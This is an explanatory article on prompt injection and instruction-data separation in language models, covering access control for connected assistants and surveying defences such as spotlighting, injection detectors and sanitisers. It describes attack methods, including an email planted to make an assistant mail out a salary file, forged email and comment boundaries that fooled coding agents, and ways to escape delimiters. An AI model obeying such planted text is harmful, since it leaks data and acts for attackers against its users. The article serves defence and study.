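# Separating instructions from data in language models, and controlling what data they can reach

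## How does a chatbot read a prompt and get at data, and what can go wrong?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a continuation of it. A chatbot is an LLM inside ordinary software that collects what the user types, adds its own text, sends everything to the model and shows the user the output. Companies now connect chatbots to mailboxes, file shares and databases, so the model also receives documents that neither the developers nor the user wrote. This creates two security problems. The model can follow text in those documents as if it were an instruction, and the chatbot can show users information they have no right to see.

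A model with instruction-data separation acts on text in the instruction part of its input and only processes text in the data part, which would rule out the planted order. To keep the wrong person from seeing the wrong file, engineers use access control, a set of rules, enforced by software, on which person or program may read or change which data. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, puts both problems at the top of its 2026 list for LLM applications, with prompt injection (the planted order) first and the disclosure of sensitive information second, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

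At a hypothetical company, an AI assistant can search the company's documents, read its current user's mail, and send mail. Ben works in payroll and is allowed to open salary files. Ana is an analyst without payroll clearance. An outsider has no account at the company but knows Ben's email address.

### One stream of tokens

Ben asks the assistant to summarise his new mail and tell him whether any of it affects this month's pay run. The model receives much more than this request, all of it as tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word.

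Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that all chat models work by continuing a sequence of tokens. The application keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (who is speaking) and some content. A template then joins the list into one string and inserts control tokens that mark where each message begins and whose it is. These markers are conventions that vary between models, even models built from the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct's format puts a pair of markers around each user message, while Zephyr-7B's puts the speaker's role in front of it. The template usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

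The model also has no memory of the conversation. At every turn, the software joins all the messages again and the model reads them in full, as Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* points out. An email added to Ben's conversation at nine is therefore still part of the input at ten, when he asks about something else, unless the application removes it.

OpenAI has published one such format in detail, the "harmony" format of its gpt-oss models, with a complete example of an input. The input is a single string that starts with a system message giving the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the date and how much reasoning it should do. A developer message follows, which most people would call the system prompt. It contains an instruction to use a friendly tone and descriptions of three functions. The rest of the string consists of a user's question about the weather in San Francisco,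 the model's reasoning that it needs the weather function, its call to that function, the result (sunny, 20 degrees), and the start of a new assistant message for the model to complete.

In this format, token 200006 marks the start of a message, 200007 marks the end, and 200008 separates the header, which names the role, from the content. These numbers are reserved, so a carefully built application never generates them from the text of an email. But they appear in the same sequence as the tokens for "sunny", and the model has no separate channel showing who wrote what. How the model interprets a marker depends on its training. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks system over developer, developer over user, user over assistant, and assistant over tool. Such a ranking is called an instruction hierarchy. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the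 intention behind it, which is that roles carry privilege and that the model should treat a tool's output as information rather than as commands.

For Ben's request, with a document search thrown in, the input would contain roughly these parts:

| Part of the input | Who can write it | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, descriptions of the tools | The company's developers | System or developer |
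| The request | Ben | User |
| Requests to use the mailbox and the search | The model | Assistant |
| The text of the new emails | Anyone who has Ben's address | Tool |
| Passages from company documents | Any employee, and anyone whose files employees save | Tool, sometimes user |

The emails and the passages are untrusted content, which is text that someone other than the operator or the user may have written. OpenAI (2024) described the user role as being both for what end users typed and a "catch-all" for other data meant for the model. An application that follows that description puts Ben's question and a stranger's document under the same label.

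### How documents and tool results get in

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a document store for passages and adding them to the model's input before it answers. A common design works like this:

1. Ahead of time, software cuts the company's documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that comes out similar for passages of similar meaning.
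2. When Ana asks a question, the software computes an embedding of the question and picks the few passages whose numbers lie closest to it.
3. It pastes those passages into the input beside her question, and the model writes an answer from them.

Closeness in step 2 measures how relevant a passage is, not whether Ana may read it. The search doesn't check permissions unless a developer adds that check.

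A tool call is a structured request by the model that software carries out, such as a search, a database query or sending mail. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, divides the process into five steps:

1. The application sends the model a request together with a list of the tools it could use.
2. The model returns a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the arguments for it.
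3. The application runs the code.
4. The application sends the model a second request that contains the tool's output.
5. The model returns its final answer, or more tool calls.

So the model only produces text requesting access to Ben's mailbox. The developers' code, which is ordinary software, either opens the mailbox or blocks the request before anything happens.

OpenAI's guide advises developers not to ask the model to fill in an argument that the application already knows. For instance, the code can supply the order number to a refund function. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also matters for security when the argument is the user's identity. If the company's code takes the identity from the login, nothing that anyone types or plants in a document can make the application treat Ana as Ben.

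### Prompt injection, and how to count it

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. In direct injection, the attacker uses the chatbot and types something meant to override the operator's standing instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool result, and needs no access to the chatbot. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the recruiter, who is the user, sees nothing odd.

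The phrase "prompt injection" appeared in a May 2022 tweet about services built on OpenAI's GPT-3. That September, Willison (2022) proposed it as the name for the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 followed an instruction contained in the text it was supposed to translate.

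Researchers usually measure injection by its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as a success and what the percentage is out of. For example, Ye and colleagues asked an AI agent (a model that makes tool calls in a loop until it finishes a task) to summarise a web page on a machine that also held a file of secrets. They ran 100 attacks and counted a success only when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server, so an agent that opened the file but did not upload it counted as having resisted. Ordinary injections hidden in the page succeeded 0–2% of the time on most of the models, and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b.

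Even a 2% success rate per attempt is risky, because an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 100, this is about 87%. The chance may be lower if the attacker keeps sending the same message, because the attempts are then not independent and may all fail for the same reason.

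Attackers don't have to keep sending the same message, though. A static attack comes from a fixed list, whereas an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it faces. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers and adaptive attacks routinely came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks. A model can pass a fixed list by learning what the usual attacks look like, which helps little against new wording. Low attack success rates also have to be read alongside utility, the share of legitimate tasks a system still completes with a defence switched on. For example, an assistant that refused to open any email would be immune to the outsider's attack, but it couldn't help Ben with his email.

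### Access control and the confused deputy

Companies had rules about who may read what long before they had chatbots. They write these rules in three main ways, which many systems combine. An access list belongs to a file or folder and names the people who may open it. With role-based rules, the company attaches permissions to a role such as "payroll clerk" and assigns Ben that role. When he moves to another department, he loses the role and every permission that came with it. Attribute-based rules test facts about the person, the data and the situation. For example, a file labeled "salary" might open only for payroll staff on a company laptop.

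Access rules of any form work only if software checks every request against them, which security engineers call complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, combines this with least privilege, giving a person or program only the access its current task needs. The paper proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and putting the checks outside it. In this design, an authorised user, an administrator or a developer sets the policy, and no outside text can expand the access it allows.

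A connected chatbot makes these old principles harder to apply, because it acts for other people. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. David C thinks this is a better model of prompt injection than code injection, and calls LLMs "inherently confusable". He cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

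### Three failures at one company

The outsider sends Ben an email that looks like a routine query about an invoice. Far below the signature, the outsider has added an instruction for any assistant processing the message to find the latest salary file and mail it to an outside address. When Ben asks for his Monday summary, the model reads the email, requests the document search, and then requests the mail tool, which sends the salary file out of the company. Security people call this exfiltration. Checking each request against Ben's rights would not stop it, since Ben may open salary files and send mail outside the company.

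This failure needs a fix in how the system interprets text. A model with perfect instruction-data separation would only have summarised the email, including the odd paragraph. Without such a model, the surrounding software can limit what the assistant does after it reads an outsider's text. Under the rule of thumb, the assistant would have had only the outsider's permissions while it handled the email, so it could not have searched payroll. The same limit would stop the assistant from checking a supplier's email against the pay file when Ben had a good reason to ask.

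Ana's case involves no planted text. She asks the assistant what the regional managers earn, and it tells her. The company had set up the document search under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and had let that account read everything because this made indexing easy. The assistant was still a deputy using its powers for someone who lacked them, though nobody had to trick it. Better separation of instructions from data would not have helped, because Ana is a legitimate user and the model correctly treated her question as an instruction and the salary file as data. The company needs to control data access instead, either by running the search with Ana's rights or by removing the passages she may not see before they reach the model.

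Suppose the company makes that repair. A week later, Ana asks when the office is moving. The search results include a page from a memo on planned redundancies, which a manager saved two years earlier in a folder open to all staff. The software checks Ana's rights and correctly finds that she may read it, so the assistant mentions the redundancies in its answer, even though she wasn't looking for secrets. This failure also needs a fix in data access, but here the permission itself is wrong, so someone has to find the memo and correct who may open it. The mistake did little harm for two years because hardly anyone browses that folder, but a search by meaning returns the memo to anyone whose question is related to it.

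Repairing data access also changes how much damage the hostile email can do. David C judges the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the assistant's tools. While the search runs under the account that reads everything, an outsider could reach the salary file by emailing any employee, including Ana. Once it runs with each user's own rights, the outsider has to email someone in payroll. The repair makes no difference for Ben, because his job requires him to open salary files and read email from strangers.

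## Why can a language model not reliably tell instructions from data?

The outsider's email works because Ben's assistant has to infer which sentences are instructions. Databases once had a similar flaw, and engineers found a complete fix for it.

### The repair that worked for databases

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the company's staff directory has a search box, and the developers build each query by pasting whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the database takes it as the end of the name and reads the rest of the typed text as more SQL. This is SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents it by sending the two parts separately:

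1. The program sends `SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?`.
2. The database parses this text. From the grammar of SQL it works out that the query searches one table on one condition, and that the question mark stands for a single value.
3. The program sends the value, and the database compares it, character by character, with the names in the table.

By step 3 the database has finished parsing the query, so it treats typed text full of SQL commands as an odd name that matches nobody. It doesn't have to detect an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) draws the general lesson that developers beat SQL injection by fixing the structure of the query in advance, and that better detection of malicious queries contributed little.

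Step 2 has no counterpart in a chatbot, because natural language has no grammar that separates commands from content. "Send the March figures to the new address" is an instruction if Ben types it, but something to report if it appears in an email he wants summarised. Which one it is depends on who wrote it and what Ben wants done with it. Role markers don't enforce that difference, because every word of the model's answer can depend on both the email and Ben's request.

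David C builds his argument for the National Cyber Security Centre on this point. A database engine executes instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. In an LLM, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". He sees detection, training and the marking of data as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. Reasoning from how the models work, he concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He therefore calls the model "inherently confusable". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he expects the LLM to remain confusable, so he advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, an LLM may be a poor choice for it.

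Language models can distinguish instructions from data to some extent. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the role of a passage's source from the hidden states of a Qwen and a Llama model (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads). To stop the classifiers from relying on formatting, the experiment reversed the link between role and format between training and testing. The classifiers still scored about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that saw only surface features scored 0.508. But the models' information about roles is only an estimate, whereas a database always treats a bound value as data. An attacker can also supply some of the clues behind that estimate. Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking partly from the style and position of a text, and even from a plain statement that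 the user wrote it.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model separates instructions from data. Given a task *s*, some data *d*, and a probe *x*, which is a short unrelated instruction, they run the model once with the probe in the instruction part, *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*), and once with it in the data part, *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*). In the formal definition, the separation score is the average difference between the two output distributions. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score zero.

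Nobody can compute that average over all possible texts, so the practical version looks for a "witness", a word that should appear only if the model obeys the probe. In one example the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch. The probe asks what a group of crows is called, and the witness is "murder". The practical scores are:

- separation = probes obeyed in the instruction part but not in the data part ÷ probes obeyed in the instruction part
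- utility = probes obeyed in the instruction part ÷ all probes

Suppose a model obeys 80 of 100 probes in the instruction part, and still obeys 60 of those 80 when they are placed in the data part. Its separation is 20/80, or 25%, and its utility is 80%. A weaker model obeys 20 of the 100 in the instruction part, and 2 of those 20 in the data part. Its separation is 18/20, or 90%, but largely because it rarely manages a second task, as its utility of 20% shows.

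Zverev and colleagues tested nine models, all now several generations old, on 9,160 such combinations. They ran each model with a basic prompt, then with the best of several prompts that explained which part to obey.

| Model | Separation, basic prompt | Separation, best prompt | Utility, basic prompt | Utility, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | 83.3% | 96.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | 79.2% | 83.2% |
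| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 36.7% | 15.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Average of the seven open models | 37.5% | 52.6% | 67.8% | 62.3% |

With the basic prompt, Gemma-2B separated instructions from data best and Phi-3-mini worst. More capable models did no better, and often worse. Zverev and colleagues suspected that these models were better at doing two tasks at once, and guessed that scale alone wouldn't solve the problem. Further training of the open models raised their average separation to 95.5%, but cut their average utility to 50.0%.

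The jump in GPT-4's score shows how much the score depends on the prompt, though GPT-4 also helped write the test, which may have given it an advantage. Even at 95.3%, it followed roughly 400 probes that it should have treated as data.

The test could overstate or understate how often models confuse data with instructions. It used the user's message as the data part, and developers train chat models to do what users ask, so answering the question about crows there isn't clearly a mistake. But a missing witness doesn't prove that the model handled the probe properly. A model asked to translate a text could leave out the probe and still get full marks. Attackers look for wording that works, whereas the probes are harmless sentences that nobody chose for their power to mislead.

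Newer models obey far fewer planted instructions, at least when those instructions come from a fixed list. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an agent running on GPT-5.2 obeyed 0.2% of 935 planted instructions. This leaves open whether further work could bring the rate to zero, and whether anyone could confirm that it had.

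### A claimed proof of impossibility

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models of the usual design. They make three assumptions about the architecture:

- Trusted and untrusted text share the same token embeddings and the same layers. A token embedding is the list of numbers that the model looks up for a token, so "send" starts out as the same numbers in Ben's request and in the outsider's email.
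- Nothing in the architecture attaches a tamper-proof mark of origin to each token and keeps the two kinds of text apart.
- The same shared computation decides whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory.

A proposed goal is "semantic-faithful control", which means that a model makes the same decisions about refusals, tools and memory for any two untrusted texts with the same meaning. Rewording an email, or adding a string of meaningless characters to it, should never change whether the assistant calls the mail tool.

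Their proof has three parts. First, the model can't perfectly recover where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted samples are equally common, the best possible guesser errs with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they don't overlap). With a TV of 0.9, for example, the guesser is wrong 5% of the time. Second, untrusted text feeds into the computation that chooses the action, as it must if the model is to answer questions about an email. Third, training covers a finite number of wordings, but one meaning can be expressed in practically endless ways, so good behaviour on the trained wordings doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the others.

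The third part is sound as a claim about guarantees, because passing a finite number of examples can't certify a model for every wording. But it doesn't follow that the property *fails* on an untrained wording, as Pant and colleagues then conclude, or that perfect prevention is impossible, as they state in a corollary. A program that learned addition from a thousand examples might add every other pair of numbers correctly too, even though the examples don't prove that it will. A model that has learned to refuse everything is a trivial counterexample, because it makes the same decision for every wording and so has the property perfectly. Pant and colleagues state an assumption that would rule this model out, but they also state that their main theorem doesn't need it.

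The first part also has a gap. Two identical tokens start with identical embeddings, but the model makes its decisions in later layers, after context has changed those embeddings. Pant and colleagues assume that trusted and untrusted text overlap in these layers, which is plausible but unproven. They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, where a statistical distance between system prompts and user messages rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 and then fell to 0.76. But two sets that don't overlap can still score below the maximum on this measure, so the measurements don't establish an overlap. The classifier score of 0.92 in *Readable Before Actionable* doesn't settle the question either, because a better classifier might score higher.

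Semantic-faithful control is also different from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every planted order, however worded, would satisfy the property because it would treat equivalent texts alike. The property would be violated by a model that ignored every planted order but refused more readily when a text was garbled. Even a correct proof about the property would therefore need a further argument to support the conclusion about injection.

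Pant and colleagues tried five known attack techniques on two small models, and both models refused every time. The attacks changed the length and tone of the answers, which the researchers concede is not strictly a violation. A 2023 attack they cite is better evidence, because it used meaningless strings to make several models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. This shows that those models lacked the property, but not that every model of this design must lack it.

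The weaker claim, that training does not guarantee a model will tell instructions from data, still holds. Narisetty and colleagues defend this claim and distinguish it from the claim that defences inside the model always fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past model-based separation.

Even if we accept the theorem, it allows very low failure rates, since a model that failed once in a billion emails would still be imperfect. It also doesn't cover systems in which software outside the model decides which actions to allow, or designs with a built-in separation between instructions and data. Pant and colleagues include *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) among these designs. It gives data tokens different embeddings from instruction tokens, but some attacks on it still succeeded.

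*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) offers a separate impossibility proof for software that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. Such software can't simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every output safe. If similar prompts get similar rewrites and safe prompts pass unchanged up to the edge of the safe region, a prompt exactly on the edge must pass unchanged too. The proof doesn't cover a filter that blocks suspicious prompts outright, because such a filter can treat two almost identical prompts completely differently.

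### Where the distinction itself falls short

Even if a model could separate instructions from data perfectly, Ben would sometimes want it to follow instructions in a document. He might ask the assistant to work through a colleague's year-end checklist, which arrives as data but contains the steps he wants carried out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents depend on this flexibility, since users give them incomplete tasks and expect them to pick up further instructions along the way. Web browsers face a comparable problem when a page loads a script from elsewhere, but a browser has the script's address and can restrict what the script does. An agent often has no reliable record of who wrote an instruction and no firm limit on what that instruction can lead it to do.

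*Semantic Overlays* (2026), which tests a way of marking data inside the model, found the same difficulty. In every attack that still succeeded, the developer had explicitly told the model to use the data as instructions. The paper compares this to a web server that runs whatever code a visitor sends. Giving the model partial permission didn't work reliably either. When the developer told it to follow a procedure but never to produce a certain string, and the procedure led to that string, the model's responses split four to two across six nearly identical versions of the test. Its training had included no rules for such conflicts. If someone has tampered with Ben's checklist, the model should follow only the steps he meant to authorise, and labelling the whole file as data doesn't identify them.

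An attacker can also do harm without giving the model any instructions. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that carries out the steps its user intended, but with a value the attacker chose, such as a bank account number. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay the invoice in a supplier's email, when the email contains the attacker's account number.

Ben could tell the assistant to accept new account numbers only from the finance director. Choi and colleagues describe an attack, agent data injection, that gets around this rule. They divide the data an agent reads into trusted data, which the tool itself produces (such as the sender's address recorded by the mail service), and untrusted data, such as the body of the email. The attacker writes a body that imitates the punctuation separating one email from the next. The model then reads part of the body as a second email from the finance director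 and does what Ben asked with the forged details. Perfect instruction-data separation wouldn't help, because the model correctly treats the sender's name as data but misidentifies where it came from.

Ordinary software prevents this kind of forgery by escaping, or marking punctuation inside the body as plain text. A strict parser never treats an escaped quotation mark as a boundary, but a language model may. Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the forged data. With escaped quotation marks, the attack succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time on JSON, a common format for structured data. Other punctuation that no parser would accept worked about as well.

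In a simulated workplace with email and banking, 49.1% of 108 forgeries succeeded against the GPT-5.2 agent that had followed only 0.2% of the planted orders. The comparison is slightly unfair because the orders came from an existing benchmark and the forgeries were new. A filter built to detect injections flagged none of the forgeries. Adding an unguessable random tag to the names of the trusted fields reduced the success rate to 28.7% and hardly affected utility. Strict tracking of where each value came from stopped every forgery, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

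The attack also worked on real products. Choi and colleagues posted a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and forged its author line to look like a project maintainer's. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) accepted the forgery and asked the developer for approval to run the attacker's command, with an explanation that repeated the forged name. Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, and that his team had not heard of any fix, "whether shipped or planned". The site said it knew of no public report of the attack being used outside research.

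## Does marking or screening untrusted text before the model reads it help?

Suppose the company rents the model behind Ben's assistant from a provider, so its developers can't retrain the model or look inside it. They still control the model's input, so they can mark which words come from an email, or run the email through a second program that looks for planted instructions.

### Marking the text

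Ben asks for a summary of an email that reads "The office moves on Monday." Under four common ways of marking, the model would receive something like this:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<The office moves on Monday.>>` |
| Interleaving a marker | `The^office^moves^on^Monday.` |
| Encoding | `VGhlIG9mZmljZSBtb3ZlcyBvbiBNb25kYXku` |
| Sandwiching | `Summarise this email. The office moves on Monday. Remember, your task is to summarise the email.` |

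Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the data, so the model reads the request last. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) called the other three methods "spotlighting" in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Each uses the system prompt to describe the mark and tell the model not to obey anything inside the marked text. The encoded version in the table uses base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, which capable models can read directly.

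Delimiters are easy to forge. An outsider who learns that the company uses double angle brackets can close them halfway through the email and write the rest as if it came from somewhere else. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters for this reason. An interleaved marker is harder to escape because it runs through the whole email, including any planted instruction. A marker placed only at spaces misses text written without them, so they suggest inserting it at random points. They also suggest choosing a new marker for every request. An attacker has a 1/*N*ᵏ chance of guessing a marker of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20.

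With encoding, the choice of code matters. ROT13 moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker could therefore send an instruction already encoded in ROT13, and the company's own software would make it readable. Base64 avoids this problem because applying it twice doesn't restore the original.

Hines and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the keyword and no summary. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, 50–60% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, the interleaved marker cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though it mostly did not harm GPT-4's performance. Both models are now obsolete, and the attacks were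 crude and not adapted to the marks.

It is also unclear why marking works. Spotlighting is meant to tell the model where text came from by marking it continuously, but Hines and colleagues admitted that they didn't really understand the effect. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's version, which inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body, and concludes that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger injections. If that is the whole effect, the protection depends on the attacker using a familiar phrase. Google's researchers also expected it to work poorly in some languages.

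### Flagging injections

The simplest screening program checks text against a list of suspicious phrases. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested such a list on 8,276 attacks from three public collections not used to design it. The list caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler attacks, which insert a request without the usual wording.

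A trained detector can do better on wording it has never seen. One approach, known-answer detection, uses a second language model as bait:

1. The software makes up a random secret key.
2. It tells the second model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and then attaches the email.
3. If the key is missing from the answer, something in the email probably distracted the model, so the software flags the email.

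*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improved this method by training the second model, the detector, to follow injected instructions more readily than usual, which makes it more likely to drop the key when it reads an attack. The training alternates between a simulated attacker and a trainer for several rounds. Let *K*(*x*) be how far the detector is from repeating the key when it reads text *x*, and *G*(*x*) how far the assistant is from doing what the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a text that makes *K*(*x*) + α*G*(*x*) small, so that the detector repeats the key and the assistant does what the attacker wants. The trainer then adjusts the detector to make β*K*(clean text) − *K*(*x*) small, so that it repeats the key for clean text and drops it for the attack. The constants α and β set how much weight each aim gets.

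In Liu and colleagues' tests, DataSentinel flagged almost no clean text and missed at most 7% of any kind of attack. The inputs were short texts for tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction. DataSentinel was less effective when the attacker wanted the same task done with a different result, such as a spam filter passing the attacker's message. It would also have no injected instruction to detect in a supplier's invoice that simply contains the attacker's account number.

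### Harmless text with the wrong words in it

Over-defence means blocking harmless text because it contains trigger words, which are words that appear in many injections, such as "ignore" in a programmer's question about whether she can ignore a warning in her code. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure it. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless text, and looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three human reviewers then narrowed this list to 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, and people checked the results.

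The over-defence score is the share of these sentences that a detector correctly lets through. Li and Liu compared it with accuracy on other harmless text and on real attacks, using the detectors of 2024:

| Detector | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless text passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
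| InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard caught 97.1% of attacks, but it also flagged nearly every harmless sentence in NotInject. LlamaGuard3 had the opposite problem and missed most attacks.

PIGuard is a small classifier that Li and Liu trained on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections. They then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. Its NotInject score rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before.

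That gain probably overstates the improvement on real mail. The extra training sentences came from the same model as NotInject, through the same kind of prompt, so they were much like the test sentences. Even with this training, the classifier flagged one in seven harmless texts outside NotInject.

### When nearly every input is harmless

Suppose a company's assistant reads a million emails and documents a year, and one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction. The company uses a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts.

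| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless texts | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,098 alerts, 99 are real, just under 1%. In general, if a share *p* of texts are attacks, and the detector catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Raising *d* to 100% would add only one real alert. To make even half the alerts real, the company would need to cut *f* to about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 harmless texts.

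Published tests are too small to show that a detector is this precise. Liu and colleagues drew 100 clean texts for each of seven tasks. A detector that raises no false alarms on those 700 texts could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 4,000 false alerts a year for the company. Showing that the rate is at most 0.01% would take roughly 30,000 clean texts with no false alarms. Liu and colleagues warn that applications may stop using a detector that raises too many false alarms.

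The result changes a lot with *p*, however. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) cites a measurement of about 200,000 real résumés, around 1% of which contained hidden injections. At 1%, the same detector produces 9,900 true alerts and 9,900 false ones per million inputs. A recruiter might well find this useful, even though Ben would soon learn to click past the warnings.

### Removing the injection instead

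A sanitiser deletes the planted instruction and passes on the rest of the email, so a false alarm removes a sentence instead of the whole message. Web developers have sanitised input for years by stripping or encoding dangerous characters. *PISanitizer* (2025) points out that a rule about characters isn't enough for prompts, because the program has to work out what a sentence is meant to do.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a language model with eight billion parameters for this job. They started from 19,000 public examples, each consisting of an instruction and a harmless text to apply it to:

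1. They kept an unaltered copy of every example, so that the filter would learn to reproduce clean text exactly.
2. They made three further copies, each with a different style of attack, and inserted an instruction from another example at the start, the end or a random point. The correct output was the text without the insertion.
3. In some copies they cut the harmless text short. Earlier versions of the filter had invented an ending after deleting an injection, and these examples taught it to stop where the text stopped.

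DataFilter reads the user's request along with the email. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that read only the email, and no attack got past it in their agent test. It blocked them by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones such as the items on a to-do list, so it would have deleted almost all of Ben's year-end checklist.

The agent test was AgentDojo, in which an agent with tools works through 97 tasks while some tool results contain injections. An attack succeeds if the agent makes the tool call the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues ran several defences in front of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the differences between rows matter more than the absolute rates:

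| Defence | Attack success, worst of four fixed attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% |
| Delimiters | 32.1% | 77.3% |
| Sandwiching | 21.8% | 82.5% |
| PromptGuard 2 (classifier) | 35.7% | 71.1% |
| DataSentinel (classifier) | 36.7% | 36.6% |
| PromptArmor (GPT-4.1 finds injections, software deletes them) | 2.5% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% |

DataSentinel did far worse here than in its own tests. It stopped few attacks, and its false alarms made the agent fail more than half the tasks it could otherwise do. Tool results look very different from the short texts on which Liu and colleagues trained it. Sandwiching, which adds the least overhead of any method, halved the attack success rate and slightly raised the number of completed tasks, perhaps because a reminder of the request helps an agent in the middle of a long job. It isn't reliable,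 though. On the planted-probe test by Zverev and colleagues, it raised the success rate of plain injections against GPT-4o from 14.1% to 17.2%.

DataFilter has the best figures, but they come from its developers' own tests against fixed attacks. An attacker who adapted to it succeeded in 83% of cases. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) uses DataFilter as a baseline for Microsoft's own filter, which also receives a description of the agent's purpose. On the paper's measure of protection success, DataFilter scored 78% and Microsoft's filter scored 85%. According to the PISanitizer paper, DataFilter mainly suits short inputs, and Wang and colleagues found that it performs poorly when the user's request is very long.

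### ResumeShield and the fence

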